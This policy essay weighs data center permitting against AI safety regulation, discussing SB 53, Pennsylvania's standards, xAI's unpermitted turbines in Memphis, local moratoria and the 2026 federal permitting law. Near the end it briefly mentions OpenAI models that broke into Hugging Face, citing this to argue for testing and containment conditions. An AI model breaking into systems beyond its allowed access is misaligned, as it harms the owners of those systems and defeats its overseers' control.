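A company can release a frontier model in California without anyone's approval, but it needs approval to build a data center. A data center is a large building full of computers, and the biggest ones for AI use as much electricity as a city. The builder needs land with the right zoning, a connection to the electric grid and often water for cooling. If the site has its own gas generators, it also needs an air pollution permit. A zoning board, a utility or a state agency can hold up the whole project by refusing one of these.

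The best defense of SB 53, that it doesn't require anyone to get permission, therefore doesn't apply to data centers. Abundance liberals who think hearings and lawsuits let a few people block too many apartments have to decide whether they think the same about data centers.

Data centers still differ from apartments. The case for apartments starts with people who need homes in a particular place. A data center serves customers who may live anywhere, employs few people once it opens, and can raise its neighbors' power bills. These are good reasons to ask more of the company that builds it, but not to let neighbors refuse it on any grounds they like.

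### Josh Shapiro's reversal

Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania is one of the abundance movement's favorite politicians. When part of Interstate 95 collapsed in Philadelphia in June 2023, he suspended the usual procedures, and crews reopened the road in 12 days. Klein and Thompson tell the story in *Abundance*. Shapiro later created a fast track for permits on large projects.

In 2025 Shapiro took the same approach to data centers. He announced that Amazon would invest $20 billion in Pennsylvania, mostly in AI infrastructure, and talked about his work to win local support for "more data centers." He said his administration was "making it easier for companies to build and grow in Pennsylvania." In August 2026 he signed an executive order with some of the strictest data center standards in the country.

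Adam Thierer and his colleague Ed Tarnowski attacked the order in the R Street Institute's *Abundance Democrats Have a Data Center Problem* (2026). They argue that the polls had changed in a year but the benefits of data centers had not, and that Shapiro was giving in to a panic fed by false claims about water pollution and energy use. They prefer Pennsylvania's Democratic senator, John Fetterman, who called a data center moratorium "China First."

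Their account of Shapiro's record is convincing, and the timing looks bad for a governor who was running for re-election. But he may also have had better reasons than polls. *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale electricity prices near some data centers had risen by as much as 267% in five years, and Cornell researchers who found that data center operators were paying only about 38% of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth. A governor who learns that households are covering the rest can reasonably ask companies to pay more, even if he welcomed them a year earlier.

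Whether Shapiro also betrayed abundance principles depends on how the standards work. In his February 2026 budget address, he had said he expected data center developers to supply or pay for their own power, conserve water, hire local workers, and deal openly with the communities around them. He offered faster permits and tax credits to those that met these standards. The demands on power and water are performance standards, since an engineer can check whether a company has met them. Local hiring has little to do with the harm a data center causes, but a company can count the workers it hires. The openness requirement is the most likely to become a veto, because officials could decide that no amount of consultation was enough.

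Thierer and Tarnowski say that the August order would put companies in "permitting hell," make them ineligible for fast-tracked permits, and leave them facing "ever-changing approval guidelines." A company that loses the fast track can still apply the ordinary way, though the wait may be long. Changing guidelines would be much worse, because a builder cannot know what will satisfy officials if they can revise the conditions while an application is pending. YIMBYs dislike discretionary approval for the same reason. Shapiro could meet that objection by fixing the rules for each project on the day the company applies, as California does for many housing projects.

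### Moratoria and majorities

Public opinion turned against data centers quickly. In polling by the news site Heatmap, 71% of Americans said they would oppose one near their home, up from 42% a year earlier, according to Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). A Gallup poll in March 2026 also found 71% opposed to a data center in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant. Opposition is lower when pollsters ask about data centers in general. In a Politico and Public First poll cited by The New Republic, 37% of respondents supported them and 28% were opposed. YIMBYs see the same pattern in housing, where many people support new construction in general but oppose it near their own homes.

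Voters in ten states considered 41 local data center measures in November 2026 and sided against the industry on 40 of them, Gioino reports. At least 17 of the measures that passed were total bans, according to Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026), in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*. They also cite a count by Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, of 106 projects worth about $198 billion that opponents helped block or delay in the first half of the year. The count combines blocked and delayed projects, so it doesn't show how much computing power the country lost.

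State governments also moved to restrict data centers. Governor Hochul of New York froze permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, stopped new connections to the grid until the state finished an audit. New Democratic governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pausing or restricting data centers.

Frazier's complaint that a few people with free time speak for everyone at zoning hearings doesn't fit these votes, in which majorities opposed the data centers. But a majority in a rich suburb may also oppose apartments, and Wiener's laws override it because the people who would have lived there had no vote. When a town refuses a data center, the outsiders affected are the customers of AI companies, who can usually get the same service from a data center somewhere else, while someone who cannot find an apartment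 near work has no such substitute. A town that refuses a data center therefore harms outsiders less than one that refuses housing, at least until so many towns refuse that computing becomes scarce.

Thierer and Tarnowski cite Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than any other American county, as proof of the benefits. Voters there have had longer than anyone else to judge. In 2025, a state legislative district that includes part of the county replaced its Republican incumbent with John McAuliff, a Democrat who had tied his opponent to data centers. One election has many causes, but unfamiliarity with data centers is unlikely to explain this result.

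### What happened in Memphis

The New Republic makes the opposite charge from Thierer's. It argues that residents need the hearings, air quality rules and lawsuits that abundance writers criticize. Its main example is Colossus, a data center that Elon Musk's xAI opened in an old appliance factory in South Memphis in 2024. The magazine says xAI started operating without going through the permitting process, "potentially illegally." It also says that more than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements and that some City Council members didn't know what the company was doing.

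The central facts are correct. The grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented local opponents, published aerial photographs showing 35 of them. None had an air permit. The county health department had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run without a permit for up to 364 days, but the law center said that exemption did not apply. In January 2025 the company applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Residents got a hearing in April, and the department approved the permit in July, about a year after the turbines began to arrive.

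The health effects are less certain. The New Republic writes of "an entire community being bombarded with toxic emissions." Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and the neighborhood already had dirty air. But tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured. Opponents answered that the tests had left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. There is better evidence that nobody checked the turbines properly in time than there is for any claim about how many people they made ill.

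Memphis is strong evidence against building faster and asking later, but weaker evidence for giving neighbors a veto. An air permit limits how much a plant may emit, and officials can measure whether it complies. If the county had required one before the turbines ran, xAI would have had to install pollution controls or wait for grid power, and residents would have known about the project. The county could have done this without giving anyone the power to reject a data center for any reason they liked. Thompson accepts that government should deal with pollution, so he has no reason to defend what xAI did.

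Abundance liberals admire speed, but fast projects can carry different risks. Shapiro reopened Interstate 95 in 12 days by suspending procedures, and xAI built Colossus in about four months partly by avoiding one. The highway had been there for decades, so everyone knew what rebuilding it would do to the neighborhood, but nobody had measured the effects of running 35 turbines in South Memphis. Abundance liberals who praise the highway project still need to explain which procedures a government may suspend, and limits on pollution should be among the last.

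The New Republic also argues that the abundance diagnosis is wrong, since "the data-center boom clearly shows that we can build." It concedes that different restrictions apply to apartments, transmission lines and data centers. Much of the boom happened on private land zoned for industry, and the companies could pay almost any price for power. Apartment builders in San Francisco have neither advantage. Once neighbors learned to organize against data centers, they stopped many of them with the usual methods of blocking construction, which is roughly what Klein and Thompson would have predicted.

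### The federal permitting law of 2026

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on December 3, 2026. It is one of the largest changes to federal environmental review since the 1970s, and most of it concerns energy.

The law sets tighter deadlines for environmental reviews and permit decisions, and it sharply limits lawsuits under NEPA. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that opponents now have 150 days to challenge a review, down from as many as six years. Only those who commented during the review can sue. A judge who finds a flaw can send the review back to the agency for correction but can no longer cancel the project's approval. Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

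Without the threat of cancellation, opponents will find it much harder to block projects using NEPA's requirement to study and publish. The agency still has to do the study and take comments, but a gap in the study won't stop construction. Other parts of the law may matter less than they seem. For example, it sends more cases directly to appeals courts, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* doubt that this will always produce faster results.

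The law also makes it harder for a president to revoke permits. The Institute for Progress, which had earlier asked for faster permits for giant computing clusters, treats this as a protection against political abuse in *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026). Wind developers had good reason to want it, since the Trump administration had tried to stop offshore wind farms that already had permits.

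Critics thought the law would mainly benefit AI companies. A coalition of 185 groups called it a "back-door deal" for data centers in the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill's Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026). The climate group Evergreen Action took the opposite view in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026). Heatmap disagreed with both sides. Citing a leaked transcript, it reported that within hours of the bill's release, opponents had planned to link it to data centers, but it also rejected supporters' claims that the bill wouldn't help data centers at all.

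Heatmap is right. The law covers transmission lines, pipelines, geothermal plants, dams and mines, and its provisions specific to data centers mostly impose requirements on them. Large data centers have to pay the infrastructure costs they create, and local governments can get technical help in assessing proposed projects. But Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to boost data centers*, points out that power is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure, so a law that speeds up power lines and gas plants will help AI companies a great deal.

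Its effect on local fights will be much smaller. Liu and colleagues report that the vast majority of data centers are on private land and need approval from state and local authorities, not federal ones. Mariel Nanasi, who is fighting an Oracle data center in New Mexico, told Liu and colleagues, "We still have the power to block many destructive projects." Willson (2026) reports in *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* that many data centers now also avoid a federal water permit because a court ruling narrowed the Clean Water Act. NEPA matters when a project uses federal land. In Nevada, an Interior Department appeals board suspended approval of the first data center on such land, finding that officials had probably broken the law by relying on a review they had written for a solar plant (Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*).

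Critics who think government lifts rules for favored industries have a better example in guidance the Environmental Protection Agency issued in the summer of 2026. It exempts power plants with no connection to the grid, such as gas plants built to run a data center, from some limits on pollutants that cause acid rain. A company that installs the right equipment can build just as fast under those limits, so the abundance argument, which is about delay, doesn't support removing them.

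Votes on the bill don't closely match views on AI. The Senate passed it 62–33. In the House, Republicans voted 203–11 in favor and Democrats 165–46 against, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Permitting 'reform' bill likely to accelerate construction of pipelines* (2026). Neither Scott Wiener, who takes office in January, nor Alex Bores had a vote. The clearest example of support for both permitting reform and AI safety is Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, one of two Democrats who wrote the law. In 2024 he also helped write a bipartisan Senate plan for AI that called for better testing of AI risks.

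We can't tell from party totals whether support for AI safety rules made a Democrat more or less likely to vote yes. Many had other reasons to vote no. In a letter, seventeen state attorneys general had objected to the changes in court review and to the limits on states' power over water quality. Even C2ES Action (2026), a climate group that strongly supported the bill, said the letter raised "hard questions." Democrats also had to trust the Trump administration to carry out the law. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) notes that the bill's other Democratic author, Sheldon Whitehouse, wanted more renewable energy, which Trump has been reluctant to support.

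### Four combinations of views

Because a data center needs permission and a model mostly doesn't, a person can hold any combination of views about the two.

| Data centers | Model safety rules | Who comes close | What they have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build faster | For | Martin Heinrich | Why they want more of the computing power that trains dangerous models |
| Build faster | Mostly against | Adam Thierer | Who pays for harm to neighbors and the public |
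| Restrict | For | Kathy Hochul | Why vetoes are bad for housing but good for data centers |
| Restrict | No strong view | Residents worried about noise and power bills | Why written limits on noise and costs wouldn't be enough |

Thierer's combination of positions is the simplest, since he objects to prior approval in both cases. But a data center that pays 38% of the infrastructure costs it creates is subsidized by other customers, and libertarians usually oppose subsidies. He can consistently support both quick permits and requiring companies to pay those costs in full.

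Residents who worry only about their own town don't contradict themselves either. They have made no claim about AI models, and many have never supported more housing. An abundance liberal who joins them has a harder case to make. If the problem is noise, the city can set a decibel limit, and a company that meets it should be able to build.

### Using local vetoes to slow AI

An abundance liberal who believes that frontier models are dangerous and that Congress won't act may be tempted to slow AI down by opposing data centers locally. A zoning board can reject a data center without proving anything about the models it would run, and opponents can always raise complaints about water or traffic for the official record. In December 2025, Bernie Sanders, who is not an abundance liberal, openly called for a national moratorium on data centers so that democracy could catch up with AI.

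The case for letting a town refuse a data center is stronger than YIMBYs may like. If AI might cause a catastrophe, the town is protecting outsiders, so Wiener's reason for overriding suburbs doesn't apply to it.

However, a town is badly placed to do this. Its council represents a few thousand residents and has no way to tell whether a data center will train a dangerous model or store hospital records. Refusing the building may not reduce the danger, because blocked projects often move to more welcoming places, as Gioino notes. The companies can also buy the town off. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, told Liu and colleagues that he expects developers to offer more concessions, such as paved roads, a new school or a ballpark, to get past communities' "effective social veto." Those concessions would not make people elsewhere any safer from a dangerous model.

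Using the veto this way also protects it for other uses. A hearing process that can stop a data center on a pretext can stop an apartment building or a solar farm the same way. An abundance liberal who defends that process for the sake of AI safety will have trouble attacking it when neighbors use it against housing. This is inconsistent, and the danger of AI doesn't change that, because the same person could instead ask for a state or federal rule on the models themselves.

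Governor Hochul's record is a harder case. In January 2026 she proposed exempting much new housing from New York's environmental review, and in March she signed the final version of the RAISE Act. She also froze permits for the largest data centers. A state government represents far more of the people affected than a town does, and her freeze lasts at most a year. If New York uses that time to write rules on power costs and pollution, and then approves every project that meets them, she will have treated data centers much as SB 35 treats housing. If she keeps renewing the freeze, she will be imposing the kind of delay that her housing plan was supposed to stop.

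### Speeding up the computers that train feared models

The opposite combination, quick permits for data centers and safety rules for models, looks more natural for an abundance liberal, but it also has a problem. SB 53 uses computing power to decide which models might be dangerous, so its supporters accept that more computing tends to produce more capable models. Someone who fears those models therefore seems to have a reason to oppose building data centers faster.

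One answer is that companies will build data centers somewhere anyway, and it is better for them to build in the United States, where governments can regulate them. This is reasonable, but if refused projects just move to another country, faster American permits add little to the world's computing power or to AI progress. If faster permits do add a lot, they also bring dangerous models closer. Advocates are sometimes inconsistent about this. When they talk about risk, they say the projects would move abroad, and when they talk about growth, they say faster permits would add a lot of computing power.

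Another answer is that society can build highways and still require seat belts. Data centers run existing models for hundreds of millions of people and train new ones, and researchers need computing power to test whether models are safe. The comparison works for someone who thinks rules like SB 53 are roughly adequate. It works less well for Wiener and Bores since their September letter, because it would be odd to ask the companies to slow down while helping them get the machines for more powerful models as fast as possible.

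Some proposals try to solve this by attaching conditions to faster construction. The Institute for Progress, in its series *Compute in America*, suggested special zones where the federal government would make it easier to build enormous AI clusters and companies would in return protect their models from theft by foreign spies. President Biden adopted a similar idea in a January 2025 executive order. It offered federal land for AI data centers, and companies that built there would have had to meet security requirements and assess the national security risks of models they developed on the site. President Trump revoked it that July in an order meant to speed up data center permits.

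Abundance liberals should be a little uncomfortable with such conditions. Klein has criticized what he calls "everything-bagel liberalism," the habit of loading each public project with so many worthy goals that it becomes slow and expensive. Chilson and Smith's proposal to favor states with "AI-friendly" rules also tied permits to AI policy. A security condition is easier to defend than theirs because it concerns what happens inside the building that gets the faster permit. It is also formally voluntary, since a company that rejects it can use the ordinary process. But if that process takes years while rivals build in months, the condition becomes compulsory in practice, and its supporters should defend it as a requirement.

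Security against theft addresses only part of the danger. It would keep a hostile government from copying a model, but nobody had stolen the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. People who worry about that kind of accident would also want conditions that require testing and containment. Those conditions would be closer to a license for the model, and the more subjective the tests, the more the conditions would resemble discretionary approval.

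Congress could have made this kind of trade in BAAJA but mostly did not. The Institute for Progress lists twelve subjects that the law addresses. The list includes higher power bills from data centers but not the security of the models inside them. Federal permits would have given Congress only limited leverage, because few data centers need one. The power lines offer more leverage, because operators of the largest training clusters depend on them and badly want them sooner.

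Large data centers are hard to hide, which helps people who want to slow AI down. An agreement like the one in the September letter needs outside verification, and inspectors could check a few dozen known sites in the United States much more easily than clusters scattered across countries that might not let them in. An abundance liberal who signed that letter could support building data centers in the United States, provided the largest sites let inspectors see how companies use the computers. Without that condition, quick permits would help the companies do what the letter asked them to delay.
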